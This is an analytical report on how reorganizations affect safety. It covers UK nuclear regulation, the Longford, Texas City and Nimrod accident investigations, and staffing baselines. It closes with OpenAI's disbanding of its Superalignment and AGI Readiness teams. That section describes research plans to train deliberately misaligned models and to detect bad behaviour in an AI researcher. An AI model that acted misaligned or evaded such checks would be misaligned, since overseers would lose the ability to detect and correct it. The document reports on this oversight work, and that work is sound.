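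The site received a Green rating again in ONR's *Dounreay* (2026), though the inspector judged only that it was "making some progress" with its safety improvements. Dounreay was still working towards a return to routine regulatory attention, including through better leadership and governance. So a site can comply with LC 36 while ONR remains concerned about how it is run. The inspections also show that ONR monitors a reorganization over several years, not just when approving the plan. They are weak evidence that the condition prevents harm, because they cover one site and nobody knows how it would have fared without LC 36.

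Paragraph 6 lets ONR halt a change. It is the strongest power in the condition, but ONR expects to use it rarely, and its guide gives no example of a halt. If ONR did stop a change, it would discuss its concerns with the licensee and consent to a revised version once they were resolved. Halts could be rare because licensees amend or withdraw bad proposals when ONR first objects, in which case the power works as a threat. ONR may also hesitate to overrule a company's management. The number of halts alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A record of proposals that licensees changed after talking to ONR would be much more informative.

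### Paperwork and delay

A common worry about management of change is that it slows managers down and produces documents nobody uses. Tait and Whitehead, safety engineers at the engineering firm Atkins, share some of this worry in *Organisational Change Management* (2017), although they support the nuclear approach and want other industries to learn from it. They warn that companies under financial pressure may see the procedure as a barrier to success and turn it into a "box-ticking" exercise, which leads to shortcuts and salami slicing. The British Energy case supports their warning, since inspectors had found the company's procedure generally acceptable on paper while some managers were relaxing its preconditions.

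The process can also cause significant delay. Twenty working days is four weeks, and a Category 1 change has to wait for as long as ONR needs to assess it. A company that is losing money may feel that it can't afford to wait. ONR says the effort should match the risk. Only a few changes should reach Category 1, local managers can usually approve those in Categories 3 and 4, and sites with low hazards can use a simpler process. Licensees can also shorten the wait by talking to ONR early.

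That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about delay, although ONR's guide gives no figures on how long its assessments take. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about box-ticking, because paperwork can be as pointless for a low-risk change as for a high-risk one. Inspection is the better safeguard against box-ticking. ONR tells inspectors to interview people from the board down to the workforce and to check that the licensee has completed the actions it promised. Inspectors should also ask whether the people in safety posts can realistically do the work, since a filled post is not sufficient evidence, and whether the board would delay a programme if staffing problems arose and it had no adequate fallback.

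### Oil, gas, chemicals and rail

UK oil, gas and chemical companies have to manage the safety risks of reorganizing, but no equivalent of LC 36 applies to them. HSE published guidance for them in 2003 with three steps, which Tait and Whitehead summarize as getting organized for change, assessing the risks, and implementing and monitoring the change. An offshore operator must describe its organization and resources in a safety case that HSE has to accept, and revise the safety case after a significant organizational change. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites have a similar duty to revise their safety reports. The rules in both industries mainly require companies to keep these documents correct. They do not require a company to classify a proposed reorganization, and they do not give the regulator a specific power to halt it.

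Tait and Whitehead seem to exaggerate when they describe nuclear power as the only high-hazard industry in the UK with a strict framework for organizational change. By their own account, main-line railway operators in 2017 had to apply a European method of risk assessment to any significant change, including an organizational one. To decide whether a change was significant, operators considered the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change was, and whether they could monitor and reverse it. They also had to count other recent safety-related changes, including those they had judged insignificant at the time, so the railways also had a safeguard against splitting a large change into small ones to avoid assessment.

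## What accidents and plant data show about reorganization and safety, 1998 to 2014

Rules such as LC 36 are based on the assumption that a badly managed reorganization can make a hazardous site less safe. British Energy's staff cuts are weak evidence for this, because inspectors stepped in before any accident happened. Official investigations of three fatal accidents are stronger evidence, since each criticized earlier organizational changes. However, a large statistical study found that US nuclear plants became safer on several measures after a change of owner. Both findings could be right, because investigations and statistics detect different things.

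### Longford, 1998

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, killed two employees and seriously injured eight. The explosion affected about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, according to *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, a page by the disaster research institute AIDR.

Clarke (2000) explains in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* that Esso moved its engineers from the site to Melbourne in 1992. Operators could still get engineering support from Melbourne, but the site had lost engineers who might notice a problem without being asked to look. Over the next few years, Esso also added troubleshooting to the operators' jobs.

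The Longford accident began when a pump shut down. Supervisors and managers did not know enough to deal with the dangers this created, and a heat exchanger ruptured. A Royal Commission concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the knowledge they needed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*, the commission also asked why Esso had never given that part of the plant a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways a process can go wrong.

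The Commission found that moving the engineers was a permanent change to operating practices, so Esso's own management-of-change policy required a risk assessment, but Esso never did one. The socialist news site WSWS (1999), which quotes this finding, thought the Commission had played down the role of cost cutting. WSWS reported that Esso cut its workforce by 16% between 1992 and 1998 and halved its maintenance jobs. A later review by the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), an insurers' association, also linked the centralized engineering support to poor plant performance that nobody challenged.

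Esso clearly skipped an assessment that its own rules required, but the assessment might not have prevented the explosion six years later. Engineers on site might have recognized the danger, but better training or a hazard study might also have been enough to prevent it. Victoria later adopted a safety-case regime for major hazard sites, as BTW Media notes.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) conducted 370 interviews for its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

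BP had acquired the refinery in 1999 by merging with Amoco. Amoco had a central group responsible for preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, which reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled this structure and spread the work across its businesses. It also sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and the central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. The refinery had nine plant managers from 1997 onwards, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

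CSB traced one of the staffing changes through to the accident. In 1999, BP combined two control-room posts, leaving one operator in charge of two process units. An assessment of the change recommended adding a second operator whenever the isomerization unit, which made high-octane components for petrol, started up or shut down. In 2001, BP gave the operator a third unit, and another assessment extended the recommendation to that unit. Managers never fully adopted the advice and brought in a second operator only for certain parts of a start-up.

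On the day of the accident, workers were restarting the isomerization unit after maintenance. The operator was running three units, which took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady conditions. The supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit replaced him. For more than three hours, the crew pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed 7.9 feet of liquid when there were 158. The tower overflowed, and the liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. Its vapour ignited near trailers where contractors were working.

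A second operator might well have noticed the overfilling, since the screens showed the flows into and out of the unit on separate pages. But the stack design dated from the 1950s, staff had already reported the faulty gauge, and Amoco had been cutting costs before the merger. The reorganization made an already dangerous refinery more dangerous, but CSB could not measure by how much.

BP's policy required managers to control the safety risks of organizational changes. They assessed the control-room post but discussed the larger reorganizations only informally, and they did not formally review the budget cuts. CSB concluded that reviewing these changes would have made the disaster less likely. It recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) require companies to review mergers, staffing changes and policy changes such as budget cuts. By March 2025, this was the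 only one of CSB's 26 recommendations still open, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. CSB rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

### Nimrod XV230, 2006

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The UK government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, which he set out in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

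Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* begins with a defence review in 1998, after which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) reorganized repeatedly while trying to save money. Its logistics organization had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. In 2000, the MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF. The chief engineer had chaired regular reviews at which senior officers had to justify each aircraft type's airworthiness, and these reviews ended with the post. Later cuts also removed much of the MOD's ability to find trends in maintenance records.

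The MOD outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, in 2004 and 2005. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said this produced a lot of paper but missed obvious risks. The MOD's project team did not check the work carefully or act as an intelligent customer. The team also rated a catastrophic fire risk from one of the aircraft's ducts as "Tolerable", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

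Haddon-Cave called the organizational pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss. They distracted the project team's leaders from the safety case and left fewer people checking their work. He thought this partly explained the leaders' failures but did not excuse them. He also listed pressures that had little to do with reorganization. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had increased the demands on the fleet, and delays to a replacement kept aircraft about 30 years old flying longer than planned. Although he criticized the effects of reorganization, he thought reform of defence procurement had been long overdue.

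In 1998, a team reviewing Nimrod airworthiness warned the MOD about low staffing, declining experience and fewer people trying to do the same amount of work. Officials dismissed this as emotive "crew-room level" comment. A working group with very little airworthiness expertise then studied how the MOD should organize safety after the defence review. It recommended a single safety authority, but the MOD did not create one.

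The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The authority was set up in April 2010 as part of the response, so the MOD used another reorganization to repair the damage.

### Reorganizations that never reach an investigator

Investigators study accidents, so they rarely see the companies that reorganized without trouble. Suppose five of 200 plants have an accident, and investigators find that four of the five had recently reorganized. This sounds damning, but what it means depends on how many of the other plants had also reorganized. With invented numbers:

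| Plants that reorganized | Accidents among them | Plants that did not | Accidents among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 4 (2.5%) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| 40 | 4 (10%) | 160 | 1 (0.6%) |

Suppose five of 200 plants had an accident, and four of those five had reorganized. If 160 of the 200 plants reorganized, the accident rate was the same with or without a reorganization. If only 40 did, the rate was 16 times as high at the plants that reorganized. The five accident reports would be identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether reorganized plants had a higher accident rate.

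A 2002 survey by Keen, West and Mannan, cited by CSB, found that only 44% of US chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their management-of-change programmes. Most companies therefore had the gap that CSB criticized in OSHA's rules, so investigators would often find after an accident that the company had not assessed an organizational change, even if the missing assessment had played no part.

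Hindsight also affects the findings. CSB modelled its investigation on the inquiry into the space shuttle Columbia accident, which looked for organizational causes as well as technical ones. This approach is sensible, but investigators who look for organizational weaknesses in a large company will usually find some.

Warnings written before an accident are better evidence, because nobody could have tailored them to fit it. At Texas City, the 1999 assessment identified both the dangerous operation and the missing person. The 1998 Nimrod warning was less specific, but it described the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands that Haddon-Cave later found. Even these warnings are a selected sample, because nobody has counted similar warnings that were not followed by an accident.

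The investigations are strongest on how a reorganization can cause harm, but they cannot show how often it does. They show that cutting one job can leave a crew short-handed years later, and that outsourcing can leave nobody able to question a safety case.

### US nuclear plants that changed owner

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities whose prices were regulated to companies selling electricity in competitive markets. Utilities sold some reactors to independent producers and transferred others to their own unregulated subsidiaries. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman calls both the sales and the transfers "divestiture" and tests whether safety changed afterwards.

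Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at divested plants with the change at the others over the same period:

effect = (divested after − divested before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose unplanned power changes fall from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at divested plants and from 1.0 to 0.8 at other plants. The estimated effect of divestiture is −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2 a year. Subtracting the change at the other plants removes industry-wide improvements.

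The comparison is valid only if both groups of plants would have followed the same safety trend without divestiture. Hausman argues that divestiture depended mostly on state electricity laws, which had little to do with how safe a plant was. Before divestiture, the two groups had similar trends, and she found no significant differences in their safety records.

An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these estimates:

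| Safety measure | Estimated change after divestiture |
| --- | --- |
| Initiating events (unplanned power changes) | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates are imprecise, so the 46% fall in fires should not be taken literally. However, Hausman could rule out even moderate increases in the number of events at the 5% significance level. Divested plants also generated more electricity, which gave them more opportunities for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, she found larger improvements, and those in initiating events and enforcement actions were statistically significant.

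Her explanation is that outages are expensive for a competitive nuclear plant, because electricity usually sells for much more than it costs to run the plant. A regulated utility could pass some of this loss on to its customers. The new owners therefore had a stronger reason to avoid faults, but also a reason to postpone maintenance that required a shutdown. She concluded that better management probably had the larger effect. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) noted that some ageing plants might be facing longer-term profitability problems. An owner who expects to close a plant has less to gain from maintaining it, so her result might not hold at such plants.

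### Minor events and rare disasters

Hausman could not observe the risk of a catastrophe directly because severe accidents are so rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and 50 divested reactors each run for ten years. We would expect 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 accidents. If divestiture made an accident ten times as likely, we would expect 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 61%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that divestiture had not raised the risk.

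That is why she used more frequent events. Such events are more informative the more closely they are related to the disaster. BP took Texas City's injury rate, one-third of the industry average, as a sign that the refinery was safe. But injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls, which have little to do with overfilling a tower. Hausman's measures are much better, because a large share of the internal faults that could damage a reactor core start with unplanned power changes. These changes are also hard to hide, since the electricity grid meters each plant's output. But her measures still might not reflect the loss of people whose work matters mainly in an emergency, such as the severe accident analysts British Energy ran short of.

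The study also doesn't show what an ownership change would do under weaker regulation, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected plants in both groups and could penalize owners who broke its rules. Hausman did not test the effect of cutting a safety team. She measured the average effect of a new commercial arrangement, so some owners could have damaged safety while most improved it.

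### Why the details of a change matter

The accidents justify treating a reorganization as a reassessment trigger, an event after which someone must check the safety argument before relying on it again. The check should cover which work the old organization did and whether the new one can still do it. The evidence does not justify presuming that a reorganization is harmful. That presumption would have counted against the US nuclear divestitures, yet measured safety improved after them.

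Performance during routine operation is a poor guide to whether a reorganization is safe. Longford could process gas without engineers on site, and one operator at Texas City could run three units on a normal day. An assessor needs to ask who will do the work during a start-up, an equipment failure or an emergency, and check that those people have the time and knowledge to do it.

A regulator or another independent person also needs to confirm that the promised safeguards are in place before a change goes ahead, because requiring an assessment does not ensure that it is done or acted on. Esso ignored its own requirement for an assessment, BP's managers did not fully adopt the recommendation for a second operator, and the MOD did not create the safety authority its working group had proposed. How often companies put promised safeguards in place without outside pressure is unknown, because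 when a safeguard works there is usually no accident to investigate.

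## How nuclear operators define the staff and skills they must keep, 2008 to 2025

An operator can tell whether a safety team has become too small only if it has first decided how many people the team needs. British Energy's English licensee had failed to do this. Each UK licensee now has a nuclear baseline, a record of the structure, staff and skills that safety requires. Managers use the baseline to assess proposed changes and also compare it with the staff they have. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes the baseline as a formal expression of the "people safety case".

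### The industry's guide

Licensees can use the Safety Directors Forum's good practice guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), to build a baseline. The forum, an industry body, published the first issue in October 2010 because licensees had little guidance. The 2014 issue added lessons from three years of experience and advice on changes to LC 36. In 2017, the forum stopped calling the document a code of practice, to make clear that licensees did not have to follow it.

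In January 2024, the working group behind the guide widened the baseline to cover security, environmental protection and ordinary workplace safety. By September, the group had returned to a nuclear baseline, with advice on using the same approach in the other areas. The guide warns that a wider baseline could draw attention away from key nuclear roles, which may be why the group reversed the change. The current issue dates from March 2025.

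The group still meets three times a year, with ONR taking part, according to the Safety Directors Forum's *Organisational Capability Working Group*. ONR also tells its inspectors to consult the guide, so the guide represents what licensees and their regulator agree is good practice. Neither offers data on whether sites with better baselines have fewer accidents.

### From hazards to posts

A licensee begins with the hazards on its site, its safety case and its licence conditions. It lists the functions needed to control the hazards, including oversight and emergency response, and decides which it must keep in-house. It then turns the functions into roles and works out the skills and number of people each role requires.

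For example, a site might store material that could start a nuclear chain reaction if workers put too much of it together. The site's safety case will set limits on the quantities. The site needs a criticality adviser, one of the guide's examples of a baseline role, to calculate those limits, check new operations against them and advise in an emergency.

A role is a specific activity or responsibility, and a post is a position on the organization chart. One post can contain several roles if the holder has time for all of them and they do not conflict. ONR gives the example of a conflict in which the same person carries out an activity and oversees it.

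The Safety Directors Forum includes any role, at any rank, in which someone's action or failure to act could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, now or later. Its examples include directors, control room operators and people who handle radioactive material. The licensee must also plan for a "fully capable organisation", able to handle normal work and foreseeable problems. This is more than the minimum needed to shut the plant down safely. A site may have to run at minimum staffing briefly, but the forum does not consider this sustainable.

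An established site can justify its staffing numbers with its own records, such as how much overtime people worked and how far maintenance fell behind at a given team size. A new site can use data from similar sites or analyse the work from first principles. ONR does not let a licensee presume that its present structure is adequate. It considers a detailed analysis of every task impracticable, and puts more weight on indicators such as backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work.

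Such records mostly describe routine operation, which was a poor guide to safety at Longford and Texas City. ONR therefore expects the baseline to also cover periods of change and possible emergencies, and expects licensees to review staff workload during emergency exercises.

### A calculation of posts

In an illustrative case, a site has 5,000 hours of criticality work a year. A full-time contract covers 1,800 hours, but leave, training, sickness and line management take up a quarter of them. The industry calls the remaining 75% the utilisation factor. Each qualified person therefore has 1,800 × 0.75 = 1,350 hours for the work, and the site needs 5,000 ÷ 1,350 = 3.7 posts, which it rounds up to four.

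| Situation over one year | Qualified hours available | Compared with 5,000 needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four qualified people all year | 5,400 | +400 |
| One of them absent for four months | 4,950 | −50 |
| One post vacant for six months, then filled by a qualified recruit | 4,725 | −275 |
| One resignation, with a trainee starting at once who needs a year to qualify and 150 hours of colleagues' time | 3,900 | −1,100 |

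Rounding up gave the team a margin of 400 hours, which a single long absence uses up. The resignation has the largest effect. The organization chart shows four filled posts all year, but one of the four people is not yet qualified, so the team is short of more than a fifth of the hours it needs.

A shortfall does not automatically make the site unsafe, because managers can postpone work, move qualified people from elsewhere or bring in contractors. ONR expects them to know where the gaps are, justify continuing to operate with them, and have a credible plan to fill them. It also expects a formal risk assessment if someone is away for more than four weeks.

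The calculation also treats the four people as interchangeable. If only one of them understands a particular process, the site could have enough hours and still lose an essential skill when that person leaves.

### Vulnerabilities behind filled posts

The Safety Directors Forum calls a current or potential weakness of this kind a vulnerability. When an organization's technical capability in some area depends on one person, it calls that person a singleton. Licensees also look for vacancies, impending retirements, overloaded staff, skills that are scarce nationally and heavy dependence on contractors. The guide gives this example of a vulnerability analysis:

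| Post or role | Number needed | Number in post | Finding | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety manager | 1 | 1 | Retirement pending | None |
| Principal engineer | 1 | 1 | Successor identified | Successor trained and available |
| Senior engineer | 2 | 2 | Retirement pending | None |
| Engineer | 1 | 1 | Singleton, no immediate successor | None |
| Technician | 1 | 1 | Competence | Development plan |
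| Safety case author | 1 | 1 | Successor identified | Successor in training |
| Policy and strategy | 1 | 4 | No weakness listed | None needed |
| Regulatory interface | 1 | 1 | Competence gaps | Development plan |

The rows add up to 12 people against a need for nine (the guide's printed totals, 15 and 14, are wrong). All three extra people work in policy and strategy, and the organization has no plan for replacing its safety manager, its senior engineers or its only engineer. A manager who saw only the totals might conclude that there was room for cuts.

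Qualified staff may know things that nobody has written down. Some licensees record structured interviews with long-serving staff before they leave, though a short notice period may not allow enough time. A licensee may train more people in scarce skills than its workload requires. Some organizations cooperate to train specialists in fields such as criticality.

The forum suggests tracking the number of singletons, the share of people in post who are fully qualified, and the number who have been in their role for less than a year or two. Some licensees review these weaknesses in each department every quarter and send the combined results to senior managers, who can deal with causes outside any department's control, such as a recruitment freeze.

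### What a licensee must keep for itself

A licensee can contract out much of its work, but it must keep a core safety capability. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the knowledge, experience and resources a licensee should keep in-house so that it can always control and oversee nuclear safety. The capability includes technical, operational and managerial staff. Some of them form the design authority, the group that understands the plant's design and keeps it sound.

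The core also includes the people who make the licensee an intelligent customer. They need six abilities, and ONR's inspectors can test each of them on a real contract. The table matches the abilities with ONR's tests:

| Ability | What the licensee should be able to do for an inspector |
| --- | --- |
| Know when work is needed | Explain how it judges that it needs outside expertise, and how the work bears on the safety case |
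| Specify the work | Explain how it derived the specification |
| Set standards | Show how it assessed the technical quality of bids |
| Supervise | Show how it monitored the work's possible effects on safety |
| Judge and accept the result | Explain how it evaluated the product and decided it was good enough |
| Own the result | Lead the presentation of the safety case arguments to ONR |

The definition in ONR's 2024 guide does not include ownership, but the one in its 2025 baseline guide does. The difference is probably small in practice, because ONR already expects the licensee in the 2024 guide to present the arguments itself and take responsibility for its decisions.

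When contractors write a safety case, the licensee must check that they are competent, that their method is suitable, and that they used the right data and assumptions. It must also understand the limits of their analysis well enough to challenge it, which the Nimrod project team failed to do with BAE Systems' work. But ONR does not require the licensee's staff to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves. Its standard is less demanding than that of the British Energy audit, which tested whether staff could take over a contractor's work. ONR now deals with the risk of losing an important contractor separately, by expecting a contingency plan.

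Inspectors also look for poor or unsafe work by contractors and ask whether the licensee had already found it. This is probably a better test than an interview, because a well-prepared manager could describe a sound process that nobody follows.

### Limits on contracting out

A licensee that contracts out work remains legally responsible for it. ONR expects each licensee to have a "make or buy" policy that accounts for both immediate and long-term effects on safety. Commercial reasons can influence the choice but should not override safety. The board should scrutinize any proposal to outsource important safety work, and ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer for everything contractors do on the site.

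ONR considers direct employment to be generally the most secure way to keep the core capability, but does not require it for every post. Embedded contractors can count as part of the core capability if they go through the licensee's training and competence checks, follow its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee. Staff on loan from a parent company can also count, provided the parent can't take them back, individually or as a group, unless arrangements are in place to maintain the capability.

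The Safety Directors Forum includes embedded contractors in the baseline if they fill continuing safety roles. It excludes contractors brought in for a specific task, such as maintaining a crane, but includes the licensee's staff who supervise them.

ONR sets no maximum share for contractors. It expects the licensee to justify its balance of employees and contractors and to keep enough direct employees to govern nuclear safety. If a licensee proposes to contract out the management of an activity, or a function essential to safe operation, inspectors may question whether it could still make and carry out its own safety decisions. This leaves much to inspectors' judgement, but a licensee could easily meet a fixed percentage while contracting out a skill essential to the site.

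### Support staff, growth and outdated baselines

Deciding where a baseline should stop is difficult because even canteen staff could be said to support nuclear safety, since they feed people who do safety work. The Safety Directors Forum thinks that examining every post with such an indirect link would divert effort from more important ones, so it generally leaves out finance, procurement and administrative staff unless they have specific nuclear safety duties.

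Changes to posts outside the baseline can still affect the staff on it. If a site abolishes an administrator's post and its engineers take over the scheduling, they have less time for safety work even though their own posts have not changed. ONR therefore expects licensees to consult the baseline when a change elsewhere could reduce the time baseline staff have for safety work.

A baseline that suits a fast-growing organization this year may be much too small the next, so ONR accepts a series of baselines, one for each phase of a project. Before a new phase starts, the licensee can use a hold point to confirm that it has the people the phase requires. A company building its first power station may depend heavily on the reactor's designer, who at that stage knows the plant better than anyone. ONR does not count the designer as part of the licensee's core capability, however long the relationship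 lasts. The company needs, from the beginning, enough staff of its own to judge the designer's work. It also needs a plan for acquiring the designer's knowledge before it operates the plant.

Baselines also go out of date, so ONR expects a review at least once a year, even if little has changed. It also wants personnel and project-planning systems to identify baseline roles so that managers can't alter them unnoticed. A gap that persists from one review to the next may mean that managers are not dealing with it, but the Safety Directors Forum points out that it may also mean the baseline is wrong. Correcting a mistaken figure is reasonable, but managers could use the same argument to lower the stated need to match the staff they had left. A reviewer can't tell the difference without knowing why the licensee chose the original number, which is why the forum tells licensees to record the safety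 reasons for each figure.

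## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, 2023 to 2024

In 2024 OpenAI closed two teams that worked on the safety of future AI. No legal requirement like LC 36 obliged the company to assess either closure beforehand, so outsiders have to judge the effects from its announcements, accounts by former employees, and press reports.

OpenAI announced the first team, Superalignment, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making an AI system follow human intentions. Developers do this partly by having people judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this method to fail once systems' work became too hard for people to judge reliably.

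The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as capable as a human researcher, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too hard to check alone. The team would look for bad behaviour in the automated researcher and warning signs in its internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI did not guarantee success and described the research as an addition to its safety work on current models.

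The Superalignment team did publish some research. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes experiments from December 2023 in which a less powerful model, standing in for human supervisors, successfully controlled a more powerful one.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised its Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mainly the specialized chips needed to train and run AI models.

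Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more between budget rounds. One source thought the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

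Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends partly on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the pledge | Units due in the first year | Units due over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
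| 5% every year | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 |

A team that received one or two units in its first year would be far behind under the first reading, well behind under the second, and on schedule under the third. The comparison is rough, because 1% to 2% of OpenAI's total in 2024 could be a larger share of what it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count chips that other groups used for that purpose.

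A pledge this vague does little to support a safety argument, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company was keeping it. A more useful pledge would have specified how much was due each quarter and which teams' work counted.

### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Sutskever was on the board that dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after the company rehired Altman. Kahn's sources said Sutskever no longer had access to the team's work or helped direct it. Superalignment had therefore lost one of its two leaders about six months before OpenAI announced his departure in May 2024.

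The sources also described Sutskever as the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. A nuclear licensee would probably have listed him as a singleton and formally assessed the risk of his long absence. Five of the sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after November. Another said the trouble had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence explains less of it.

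Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. According to Goldman (2024), he also told OpenAI's staff he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed. OpenAI then told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team after ten months and moving them elsewhere in the company.

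Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Anonymity makes the sources' accounts harder to check. But because of the agreements, the silence of employees who left earlier is not good evidence that they were satisfied.

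### OpenAI's explanation and its new committee

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

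OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to this explanation but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

A reasonable argument for OpenAI's approach is that a separate team can develop a method that the people training the next model never use, whereas a researcher who works alongside them can try it during training. The danger is that long-term research then has to compete with product launches, without a manager whose main job is to defend it. Which effect was larger depends on what those 25 or so people worked on afterwards.

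On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included four directors, among them Altman, and five senior staff, among them John Schulman, the head of alignment science. OpenAI therefore still had a senior manager for alignment research after Leike left. In August, however, Schulman announced that he was moving to Anthropic, a rival developer (ITPro, *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*).

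In September the committee became an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left the committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, had authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests of a new model, o1.

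The committee strengthened oversight but could not replace Superalignment. Directors can hold back a model if they see worrying test results, though they still depend on researchers to develop tests that would reveal the problem.

### AGI Readiness

OpenAI broke up the second team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team considered policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board.

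Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers published, but OpenAI's limits had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as independent of the industry. He had already done much of what he set out to do, including telling executives and the board where he saw gaps in OpenAI's preparations. He did not present his departure as a protest. He still recommended working at OpenAI and thought recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction.

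He judged that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also distinguished being ready in 2024 from being on track to be ready in time, which would depend on safety culture, regulation and the difficulty of the technical problems. His statement is therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems when quoted alone.

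The AGI Readiness team's economists moved to a group under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage worked with his colleague Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. So there was at least a partial handover, though Brundage did not list the projects that moved or stopped.

Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, described its closure in court in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. (The same report places the end of Superalignment in late 2024, which conflicts with news reports from May 2024.) The jury found for OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia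 Inquirer (2026). The suit was about the company's mission, so the verdict does not settle how the closure affected safety. Campbell's experience does show that closing a team can cost a company that team's work, even if its members can look for other jobs there.

### Which safety claims depended on the teams

Superalignment did technical research on systems that did not yet exist, while AGI Readiness worked mostly on policy and advice. Neither team was responsible for testing models before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's frontier safety framework at the time, assigned that job to a team called Preparedness.

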